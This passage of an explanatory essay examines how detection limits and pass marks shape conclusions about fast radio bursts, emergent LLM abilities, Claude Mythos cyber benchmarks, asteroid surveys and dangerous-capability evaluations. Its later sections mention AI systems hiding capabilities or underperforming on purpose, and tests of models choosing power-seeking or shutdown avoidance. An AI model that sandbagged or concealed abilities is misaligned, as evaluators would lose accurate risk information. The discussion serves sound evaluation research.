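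Brief follow-up observations reveal little about whether a source repeats. In one search described in *A Brief Review on the Statistical Properties of Fast Radio Bursts*, the very sensitive Chinese telescope FAST watched 36 sources that had each been seen to burst only once. It observed each for ten minutes and detected nothing. If all 36 sources burst at the same rate, those six hours of observation rule out only rates above one detectable burst every two hours.

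A long silence is also less informative when bursts arrive in clusters. *FRB 20210601A* (2026) reports a source whose nine detected bursts all came within two minutes, with no others in years of monitoring before and after. If CHIME had missed those two minutes, it would have no record of the source.

### Differences in distance and luminosity

Known repeaters are also nearer than apparent one-offs. Cook and colleagues compared the two groups' dispersion measures, which tend to increase with distance, after subtracting the Milky Way's contribution. The medians were 353 parsecs per cubic centimetre for repeaters and 525 for one-offs. If both groups had the same distribution, a difference this large would arise less than once in 100,000 samples.

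This shows that the samples differ, but requiring two detections would make them differ even if all the sources were alike. When a survey expects $\lambda$ bursts from a source and $\lambda$ is small, the chance of detecting at least one is about $\lambda$, and the chance of detecting at least two is about $\lambda^2/2$. If a source were far enough away that only a tenth as many of its bursts were detectable, it would be about ten times less likely to enter the catalogue and about a hundred times less likely to enter it as a repeater. *A multi-telescope fit to the FRB population, allowing for FRB repetition* (2026) notes that all sources therefore tend to look like one-offs at great distances. James's model includes this effect and can account for the difference in dispersion measure with a single population.

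Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the spectral morphological division of fast radio bursts*, apply the same reasoning to luminosity and name Malmquist bias as a cause. They compared the repeaters with one-off bursts that cover a wide range of radio frequencies. The one-offs had a median luminosity about ten times that of the repeaters, and a median redshift of 0.45 compared with 0.25. A burst at the larger redshift must be about four times as luminous to look equally bright, so the difference in median distance accounts for a factor of about four. Something else must explain the remaining factor of about 2.5.

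Part of the remainder may come from how the groups were chosen. Sun and colleagues selected their one-offs with an algorithm that used brightness as one of its inputs. They also counted bursts instead of sources, so a very active repeater counted many times toward the median.

### Differences in duration and bandwidth

Bursts from repeaters typically last longer than one-off bursts and cover a narrower band of frequencies. Sun and colleagues ran an algorithm on eight measured properties of 4,527 bursts, without including which sources repeated. The algorithm divided the bursts into two clusters, and 94% of those from known repeaters fell into the cluster with longer, narrower-band bursts. When the researchers used only one burst from each repeating source, the figure dropped to 72%, so a few active sources had made the division look clearer than it was.

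The two clusters do not match neatly with two kinds of source. The cluster that held most of the repeaters also held 1,518 apparent one-offs, and 23 of the 83 repeating sources produced bursts of both kinds, which should not happen if each kind of burst came from only one class of source. A burst's energy does not reliably identify its class of source either. *A Practical Framework for Estimating the Repetition Likelihood of Fast Radio Bursts* (2025) describes a finding that the most energetic bursts of one very active repeater closely match the energy distribution of the one-offs. A possible exception is FRB 20250316A, a 2025 burst mentioned by Cook and colleagues that seems hard to reconcile with the burst energies of well-studied repeaters.

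Sun and colleagues also calculated how likely CHIME was to miss a second burst from the one-offs that look like repeaters. If these sources do repeat, 95.5% of them had more than an 80% chance of showing no further burst. They could therefore be repeaters even though CHIME detected only one burst from each. The calculation is not independent evidence that they repeat, because it takes its burst rates from Yamasaki's model, in which slow repeaters are already very common.

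CHIME's detection limit also makes repeaters look rarer than they are. A long or narrow-band burst stands out less from the noise than a short, broadband burst of the same total energy. Repeaters usually produce long, narrow-band bursts, so CHIME misses more of them. This bias does not explain why repeaters produce such bursts.

A single population can produce the difference only if its more active sources tend to emit bursts that last longer and have narrower bandwidths. The evidence for this is mixed. Cook and colleagues found no significant relation between burst rate and duration among 39 repeaters, though they caution that the sample may be too small to reveal a weak one. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found burst rate was related to both duration and bandwidth.

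### Comparing the observed gap with the expected one

Eddington's test applies to any apparent division, including one between AI models. It starts by assuming a single population and calculating how large a gap the selection would produce. If the observed gap is much larger, selection alone does not explain it.

| Apparent division | Gap from selection alone | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity of giants and dwarfs, type M | 1.8 magnitudes | 11 magnitudes |
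| Luminosity of giants and dwarfs, type G | 1.8 magnitudes | 6 magnitudes |
| Distance of repeaters and one-offs | Similar to the observed gap in James's model | Median dispersion measures of 353 and 525 |
| Duration and bandwidth of bursts | Not yet known | Clear difference |

Astronomers cannot fill in the last row until they know how CHIME's sensitivity depends on the form of a burst. The CHIME team measures its selection function by adding artificial bursts to the data. According to *Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function* (2026), these bursts have so far had only one component, and the analysis does not model how the shape of a burst's spectrum affects its detection. Cook and colleagues report that the team is preparing artificial bursts that look more like those of repeaters.

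The test also depends on knowing the spread within the population, $\sigma$. Eddington had Russell's measurement of it. If he had been free to choose $\sigma$, he could have explained the gap between giants and dwarfs by setting $\sigma$ to 2.8 magnitudes. Astronomers who model fast radio bursts have more of this freedom, because they adjust the distribution of burst rates to fit the same catalogue they are trying to explain. Their ability to reproduce the data with one population is therefore weaker evidence for a single population than it would be if the burst rates were known independently.

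Even if selection fully explains a gap, there could still be two real classes. James points out that we cannot in practice use observations to distinguish a source that repeats extremely rarely from one that never does. A longer survey could show that more of the sources seen only once so far do repeat, but there would always be some that had not repeated yet.

Physical evidence could settle the question for particular sources, much as Eddington used stellar densities. Lin and colleagues checked whether any of their ten bursts coincided with a gamma-ray burst or with gravitational waves from a collision involving a neutron star, and found no match. Cook and colleagues report that astronomers have not definitively linked any fast radio burst to an event that destroyed its source.

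## When gradual improvement looks like a new kind of model

Evaluators often turn several attempts into a verdict that a model can or cannot do a task. Suppose that an evaluator runs a task five times and counts it as solved if at least two runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the task counts as solved is

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no success and of exactly one success. A model with a 10% success probability passes 8% of the time, and one with a 50% success probability passes 81% of the time. Requiring a second success protects against a lucky run or a grading error, but it raises the 95% detection limit from 45% to 66%.

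The table shows six invented models, each with three times the odds of success of the one before.

| Model | Success probability | Chance that the task counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 21% | 29% |
| 5 | 45% | 74% |
| 6 | 71% | 97% |

The improvement is perfectly steady when measured by the odds, but an evaluator would probably report that the first three models cannot do the task and the last two can.

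This effect is strongest when all the tasks in a test are about equally hard. If their difficulty varies widely, an improving model passes them one after another and its total score rises gradually. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models with large token budgets reached harder tasks and also solved them more reliably. A count of solved tasks doesn't distinguish these two improvements, because greater reliability alone can raise a task's success rate above the pass mark.

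### The claim of sudden jumps

Researchers argued over this problem for years under the name of emergent abilities. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), most researchers use a definition that Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance until models reach a critical size, then climbs steeply. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. If they were right, a harmful ability might also appear without warning.

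In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the measurements had produced the jumps. They blamed all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with a single mistake. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of getting a whole ten-token answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. They also blamed test sets that were too small to register low success rates, so weak abilities scored zero.

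In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) accepted the second explanation but not the first. Scores on a smoother metric may improve steadily, but that doesn't explain why exact match rises so suddenly. Exact match is often what people care about, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all.

### Sampling until a success appears

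Hu and colleagues kept the strict metric and made the test more sensitive. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number generated. If the first correct answer is the 20,000th, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. They stopped after 100,000 answers. By the rule of three, a question with no correct answer by then has a success probability of at most about 0.003%.

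They applied this to two series of models that they had trained themselves, with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Success rates that an ordinary test would have recorded as zero turned out to be around 1 in 100,000, and they rose steadily with size. On three tasks the rise followed a simple formula,

$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $P$ is the success rate, $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ depends on the difficulty of the task and $\alpha$ sets the speed of improvement. The formula comes from an older finding about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls as a power of model size. For a given token it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right one, so adding it up over all the tokens in an answer gives $-\ln P = cN^{-\alpha}$.

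Suppose that $\alpha$ is such that a tenfold increase in size halves $-\ln P$, which is the same as taking the square root of $P$. Starting from 0.01%, the success rate then rises to 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. An evaluator who asks each of 20 questions once would probably see no successes from the first two models and several from the fourth, even though the formula has no jump in it.

To test the formula, Hu and colleagues fitted it to the smaller models and predicted the success rates of the largest. On a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. Their other three predictions were too high by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The worst was for a task that asks for the name of a film represented by emoji, which researchers had often cited as an example of emergence. The largest model succeeded at it 0.26% of the time. For these predictions they fitted each question separately.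 A simpler fit to each whole test gave errors of 9 to 21%.

The small rates are probably too high because stopping at a success gives lucky early successes too much weight, much as in Eddington bias. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000 when sampling stops at the first success, and about 2 in 1,000 when it stops at the second. The inflation is greatest for the rarest successes, so it raises the smallest models' estimates most. This could have made the improvement look slower than it was, but could not have created the improvement.

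Better measurement did not make performance predictable on every task. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks, each with only 20 questions, in which a model must pick up a deliberately unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the success rate rose smoothly but faster than the formula allows, as if $\alpha$ grew with model size. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 answers, so the shape of the curve remained unclear.

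A common explanation for sudden improvement is that a task has many steps and the model must get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that, if each step follows the formula, performance on the whole task would grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits the model. They suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves fastest with size eventually dominates. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it also had more adjustable constants, and they describe their check as superficial. If they are right, forecasts based on small models may be misleading, because the mechanism that will dominate in large models contributes almost nothing in small ones.

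Later research partly supports both sides. Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others. A gradual curve can also be misleading. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results may fall into two separate groups even though their average rises gradually with model size. Averages can also hide change when performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions.

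Berti and colleagues therefore prefer evidence from inside the model that a compact mechanism explains the ability and that altering this mechanism changes the model's behaviour. Researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities this way.

### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

A newer dispute is about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives models new skills or makes rare successes common. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and successful approaches become more likely.

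The main evidence for the second view comes from comparing models' scores with one attempt at each problem and with many. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did better than the originals with one attempt but worse with a large number. To see how this can happen, suppose that training raises the success probability on one problem from 30% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 16% to 48%. With 128 attempts at each, it falls from 96% to 50%. There is also a theoretical reason to expect few new skills, since a model earns no reward for a solution it never produces.

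In reply, other researchers built artificial tasks that require a model to combine simple skills, and found that training also raised scores when the model was allowed many attempts. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that chance rises to about 17%.

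Wang and colleagues tested whether training can create new capabilities, using four made-up systems of algebra that models could not have seen. They trained models from three families on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. They treated a problem as beyond the original model if all 128 of that model's answers were wrong. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate among that 22.6% was about 60%. They conclude that the training created new capabilities.

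That conclusion depends on the detection limit. Wang and colleagues calculate that no successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a success probability of up to 2.3%. In their example of a five-step problem, the original model has a 0.24% chance of success per attempt. It would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 91% of the time. The original models may therefore have already had some of the new capabilities but succeeded too rarely for the test to detect them. Sampling the original models as heavily as Hu and colleagues did would show how many of the capabilities were already present.

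Both sides could accept that training strengthens steps the model can already do. They disagree about whether a model that succeeds at a step once in 400 attempts can already do it. Either way, the change from once in 400 attempts to once in six matters in practice. The results also support part of what Yue and colleagues found, because the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single steps they had mastered.

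### The browser test of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations because of the model's skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe it as "in a different league" from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Their clearest comparison is a test of turning known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

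Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the standard version of the test, which makes five attempts from each of 50 starting points, or 250 in all. A transcription of the card's results, *Firefox 147*, gives success rates of 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview, which correspond to exactly 2 and 181 successes. An evaluator who made only five attempts and required two successes would almost certainly have concluded that Opus 4.6 could not do this and that Mythos Preview could.

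To check whether the two models really differ in kind, we can apply the test for false classes and estimate how large a gap the measurement alone could produce. Chance explains very little of the gap. Two successes in 250 attempts are compatible with a true success probability of up to about 2.5%. Attempts from the same starting point may not be independent, but even if the results were only as informative as two successes in 50 independent attempts, the upper limit would be about 12%, far below 72%.

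The pass mark explains more. The test also records partial success. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give results for later models.

| Model | Full successes in 250 attempts | At least partial | Share of these that became full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 88 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 172 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 218 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 210 | 86% |
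| Mythos 5 | 221 | 225 | 98% |

Mythos Preview scored 90 times as high as Opus 4.6 when only full successes counted, and five and a half times as high when partial successes counted too. The stricter count hid much of what Opus 4.6 could do and almost all of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Counting partial successes does not remove the difference in the last column, which is that Opus 4.6 rarely finished once it had got partway, while Mythos Preview usually did.

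The make-up of the test probably exaggerated the jump as well. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whatever the starting point, so the 250 attempts were more like repeated attempts at one task than attempts at 50 different tasks. A steadily improving model goes from failure to success most abruptly on a test like that. Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models when Anthropic removed the two flaws, so the flaws do not account for the whole difference.

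Tests with more varied tasks show a smaller gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 898 flaws in many programs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, a ratio of about ten. On another test, with 41 flaws, Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 21, and no other model fully succeeded on any under the same conditions. Judged by full successes alone, this looks like a difference in kind. The test also awards points for 16 intermediate skills, and the gap in points is smaller. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 points, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.02 and Opus 4.7 averaged 3.46.

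### Models in between

In April 2026, no model had scored between 2 and 181 successes on the browser test. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have since landed in that gap, much as slow repeaters filled in the range of burst rates. Their scores count against the idea that there are two separate kinds of model. They do not show that progress up to Mythos Preview was gradual, because both models came out after it and may have benefited from the same advances. Opus 4.7 is also a poor guide, because Anthropic deliberately scaled back its cyber abilities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

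A comparison with general ability gives some further support for a difference of degree. Anthropic combines many tests into a single capability index. On the 11 tests used for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, so Opus 4.8 is a third of the way from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. Taking the logarithm of the odds of success puts the browser results on a similar scale. On that scale, Opus 4.8 is 39% of the way, using a later run in which Mythos Preview succeeded 177 times. A steady rise in general ability would produce roughly the sharp jump seen in the raw counts. This is only one comparison among three models, though, and Opus 4.7's position is based on three successes.

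The index itself may contain a real acceleration. Anthropic found that its capability trend bent upward at Mythos Preview, though the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method used. It attributed the bend to specific advances by human researchers.

### An isolated break or a faster trend

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, provides the best estimate of how much of the apparent jump remains after allowing for the limits of individual tests. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one scale, so that no single pass mark dominates. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

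If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, models made roughly nine months of progress in the two months between it and Mythos Preview. The acceleration is large and probably real, but much less dramatic than a 90-fold increase in successes.

A test that is too hard can exaggerate a jump between models by recording the weaker one as a zero. Limits at the top of the scale had the opposite effect when Mythos Preview was compared with GPT-5.5. Both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which made them look equally good. Some of those comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Harder tests then showed a clear difference.

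These results mainly concern exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding new ones. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

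AISI leaves open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Both were well above its February 2026 trend, in which task length doubled every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Leaving out any one earlier model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a single unusual model did not create the February trend. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it, so they show hardly any break.

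AISI cannot tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview is, because even AISI's longest tasks were too easy for it. The browser test will not help much either, now that Mythos 5 succeeds in 221 of 250 attempts. Mythos Preview still stands out on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later version of it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have not completed it.

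A steady trend can still have sudden consequences, as podcast host Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* When the consequences arrive depends partly on how many attempts a user can make. On the browser test, Opus 4.6 would have been useless to someone with a single attempt, but someone who could make 300 independent attempts and check each result would have had a 91% chance of at least one success.

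## Whether the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to detect

A detection limit matters most when it hides something dangerous, and the worst case would be if the greatest dangers generally gave the weakest signals. Searches for near-Earth asteroids are a good way to check for this pattern, because astronomers can estimate both how much harm an asteroid would do and how likely a telescope is to find it.

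### Which asteroids the surveys miss

Astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids at the start of December 2026, according to the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre (*Newsletter December 2026*). The largest would do the most harm and are also the easiest to spot, as ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) points out. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate figures by size.

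| Diameter | Share discovered | Harm from an impact |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 95% | Global catastrophe |
| 140 m to 1 km | 40% | Devastation of a region or continent |
| 45 to 140 m | 10% | Destruction of a city |

Surveys have found nearly all of the largest asteroids, which are individually the most dangerous. The remaining risk also depends on how many asteroids are still undiscovered. *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (NASA, 2025) estimates that about 50 asteroids over one kilometre and about 14,000 over 140 metres have yet to be found. If every asteroid is equally likely to hit the Earth, an impact by one of the 14,000 is 280 times as likely as an impact by one of the 50. The smaller asteroids therefore carry most of the remaining risk, unless a kilometre-sized impact would do more than about 280 times as much harm on average, which it might. *Placing the Near-Earth Object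 Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an asteroid of 140 to 200 metres could fall in the ocean and kill nobody, while the largest could affect everyone on Earth.

Darkness is a better example of a weak signal hiding a danger. An asteroid's diameter is

$$D = \frac{1329\ \text{km}}{\sqrt{p}} \times 10^{-H/5}$$

where $p$ is its albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, and $H$ is its absolute magnitude, which for asteroids means brightness at a standard distance from both the Sun and the observer. Astronomers usually treat an asteroid with $H$ below 22 as more than 140 metres wide, which is right for an albedo of 0.14. If the albedo is only 0.05, an asteroid with $H = 22$ is 237 metres wide and has nearly five times the volume. Of two asteroids that look equally bright at the same distance, the darker one is larger and would do more harm.

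Surveys in visible light can severely under-represent dark asteroids (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, *NEOMOD 3*, 2024). Infrared telescopes largely avoid the problem, because a dark surface absorbs more sunlight and gives off more heat. In *The Population of Tiny Near-Earth Objects Observed by NEOWISE* (2013), the smaller asteroids appeared more reflective among those discovered in visible light, but an infrared sample showed almost no such trend. Nesvorný and colleagues later found some evidence that small asteroids really are more reflective on average, so selection may have exaggerated a real trend.

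Uncertainty about size also makes it hard to say what share of asteroids has been found. Nugent and colleagues list estimates between 38% and 55% for asteroids over 140 metres. For those over one kilometre, *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives 88%, lower than the usual 95%. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that only 830 ± 60 kilometre-sized asteroids exist, although NASA counts 874 already found. In five months, revised brightness measurements removed 49 asteroids from the list of those bright enough to count as a kilometre wide, about as many as NASA thinks remain undiscovered.

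Some asteroids go undetected because they are close to the Sun in the sky, where ground-based telescopes cannot search. Hadjara and colleagues cite the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 as an example. It was only 18 metres wide but injured more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). A more sensitive telescope pointed at the night sky would not have detected it, just as a larger token budget does not reveal an ability that no task tests.

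Better surveys will close part of the gap. A US law required NASA to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulates ten years of observations by the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which would find about 72% of them. Nugent and colleagues argue that the undiscovered asteroids probably follow orbits like those of the known ones, because estimates of how often such asteroids hit the Earth have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, while the number of known asteroids has grown enormously. Evaluators can't assume that undetected AI capabilities resemble the known ones, because each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

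### If tests become less sensitive as danger rises

No property of AI capabilities determines both harm and detectability the way diameter does. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates what would happen if evaluators were worse at detecting more severe capabilities. It places every test on a single scale of danger, $y$, and assumes that an AI system has a true level $y_t$ on that scale. Tests for levels above $y_t$ never detect anything. Tests for lower levels may detect the capability or miss it, and a sensitivity rate $r(y)$ describes how well they detect it near each level. If the rate is constant, the chance that every test in a range of width $w$ below $y_t$ misses is $e^{-rw}$, the same formula as for a radio source with no detected bursts. Over one unit of the scale, that chance is 14% if the rate is 2, and 82% if it is 0.2.

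The evaluator's estimate, $\hat y$, is the highest level at which any test detected a capability. The estimate can be $y$ or lower only if every test between $y$ and $y_t$ missed, so

$$P(\hat y \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose that the true level is 8 and that the sensitivity rate is 2 below level 5 but only 0.2 above it. The estimate will be 5 or less with probability $e^{-0.2 \times 3}$, or 55%. Its average is

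$$\langle\hat y\rangle = y_t - \int_0^{y_t} P(\hat y \le y)\,dy = 8 - 2.5 = 5.5$$

The bias is therefore −2.5. (Bova, Di Stefano and Han call the bias positive, but they define it as the average estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative.) The next table repeats the calculation for other true levels.

| True level | Chance that the estimate is 5 or less | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
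| 5 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 82% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 55% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 37% | 6.7 |

The true level doubles from 5 to 10, but the average estimate rises by less than 50%. An evaluator who trusted the estimates would think progress had slowed while the systems were becoming more dangerous.

Warnings would also come late. Suppose a developer has promised new safeguards once a system passes level 5, and the true level rises by one with each new system until it reaches 10. If the sensitivity rate stayed at 2, the tests would detect that the threshold had been passed when the true level was, on average, half a unit above it. With a rate of 0.2, the tests would have a 37% chance of never detecting this, and otherwise the average delay would be about two units. Good tests below the threshold do not help. When Bova and colleagues set the threshold above the point where sensitivity dropped, the chance of missing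 the crossing was over 80%, however sensitive the lower tests were.

They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators will fall further behind as systems improve if they test only near the current level. Testing only at the threshold for the more severe dangers will give them no sign that systems are approaching it, and they may cut the budget because nothing seems to be happening.

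All these results depend on the choice of $r(y)$. If the two rates in the example are swapped, so that the tests are more sensitive to the greater dangers, the average estimate for a system at level 8 is 7.5. The calculation shows the effect of falling sensitivity, but it is not evidence that sensitivity falls. Bova, Di Stefano and Han give two reasons to expect this: competition leaves developers less time to design tests for new dangers, and more capable systems may learn to hide what they can do. They did not estimate the rate for any real set of tests. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and concluded that the results were too hard to translate into sensitivity rates.

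The most doubtful assumption is that danger can be measured on a single scale. A system may be far ahead of others in cybersecurity and behind them in biology, and rankings can change even within one field. Claude Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test, but of the two, only Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. If a single scale were accurate, a model could lead on one test and trail on the other only by chance. A combination of capabilities may also be more dangerous than any of them alone, which a single number cannot represent.

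The calculation also excludes false alarms, which matter a great deal because the estimate is a maximum. If tests between levels 8 and 10 produced false alarms at a rate of 0.1 per unit, the estimate for the level-8 system would be too high 18% of the time. The calculation also treats the test results as independent, but weak elicitation, or a system that underperforms on purpose, could make all the tests miss together.

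### When a rare success is enough

A weak ability can do harm if people try often enough. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Ten test attempts will then all fail 99% of the time, and the evaluator can report only an upper limit on the success rate. After release, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000.

The argument is weaker if the attempts are not independent. An AI system might succeed every time against one target in 1,000 and never against the rest. Criminals who don't care which company they break into could try 10,000 companies and expect about ten successes. Someone targeting a particular company would almost certainly fail, however many times they tried.

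The user must also be able to recognise a success easily. A user can test an attack on a browser by running it, but checking instructions for making a dangerous substance may take a laboratory and a skilled chemist. If a user's check wrongly accepts 5% of failures, the ten real successes in 10,000 attempts will be mixed with about 500 false ones.

AISI's cybersecurity runs with large token budgets cost about $10 each on average, so at one success in 1,000 attempts, the expected cost of a success would be $10,000, which many criminals could afford. A failed attempt in the real world may have much worse consequences. If one failure in 100 leads to an arrest, the chance of succeeding before the first arrest is only about 9% at the same success rate.

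These obstacles matter less when the harm comes from the AI system's own behaviour. If a model takes a destructive action once in a million conversations, ordinary use supplies the attempts, and the action does damage whether or not anyone recognises it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from test queries

Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating what will happen at the larger scale. The method measures, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that doesn't seem to produce the behaviour may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and these small probabilities contain information that a list of unsuccessful queries does not.

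Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the most effective of $n$ queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that $-\ln(-\ln Q)$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger $n$. This is equivalent to

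$$Q(n) = e^{-cn^{-\alpha}}$$

where the test results determine $c$ and $\alpha$. Hu and colleagues' formula for the success rates of larger models has the same form, with model size in place of the number of queries, so the probabilities can climb just as steeply. If the most effective of 1,000 test queries works 0.01% of the time, the most effective of 100,000 might work 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries per substance. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes far less computing than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast this probability for the most effective of 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of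 ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes.

The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Because 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. These large errors probably occurred mostly where the true probability was tiny, since the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of mistake. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten.

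In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information about the substance. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective query would work more than half the time. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether unusual instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points when no test instruction had made the model choose the harmful action more than half the time, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

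The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Each forecast also depends on only ten queries, so a different test sample can change it considerably. The method is harder to apply to agents because an evaluator would have to run a long task many times to estimate even one small probability. The chemical and biological experiments measured how often a model gave information it had been trained to withhold, so they did not test whether rare successes at difficult tasks follow the same pattern.

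### Harm that requires reliable ability

A rare success is of little use to an attacker who needs many successes in a row. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a system that completed each one half the time would finish the attack about once in four billion attempts. To have a 1-in-1,000 chance of finishing, it would need to complete each step 81% of the time, and an evaluator who tested any single step five times would almost certainly detect that ability. If severe harm requires this kind of reliability, the most dangerous systems, like the largest asteroids, should be the easiest to detect.

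In practice, some steps of an attack are much harder than others. A system that always completed 31 of 32 steps but completed the last only once in 1,000 attempts would finish the whole attack equally rarely. Testing each step separately would probably miss the rare success, but it would show that the system can do every other step, which is itself a warning. Testing the whole attack at once can miss even a reliable ability if the token budget is too small.

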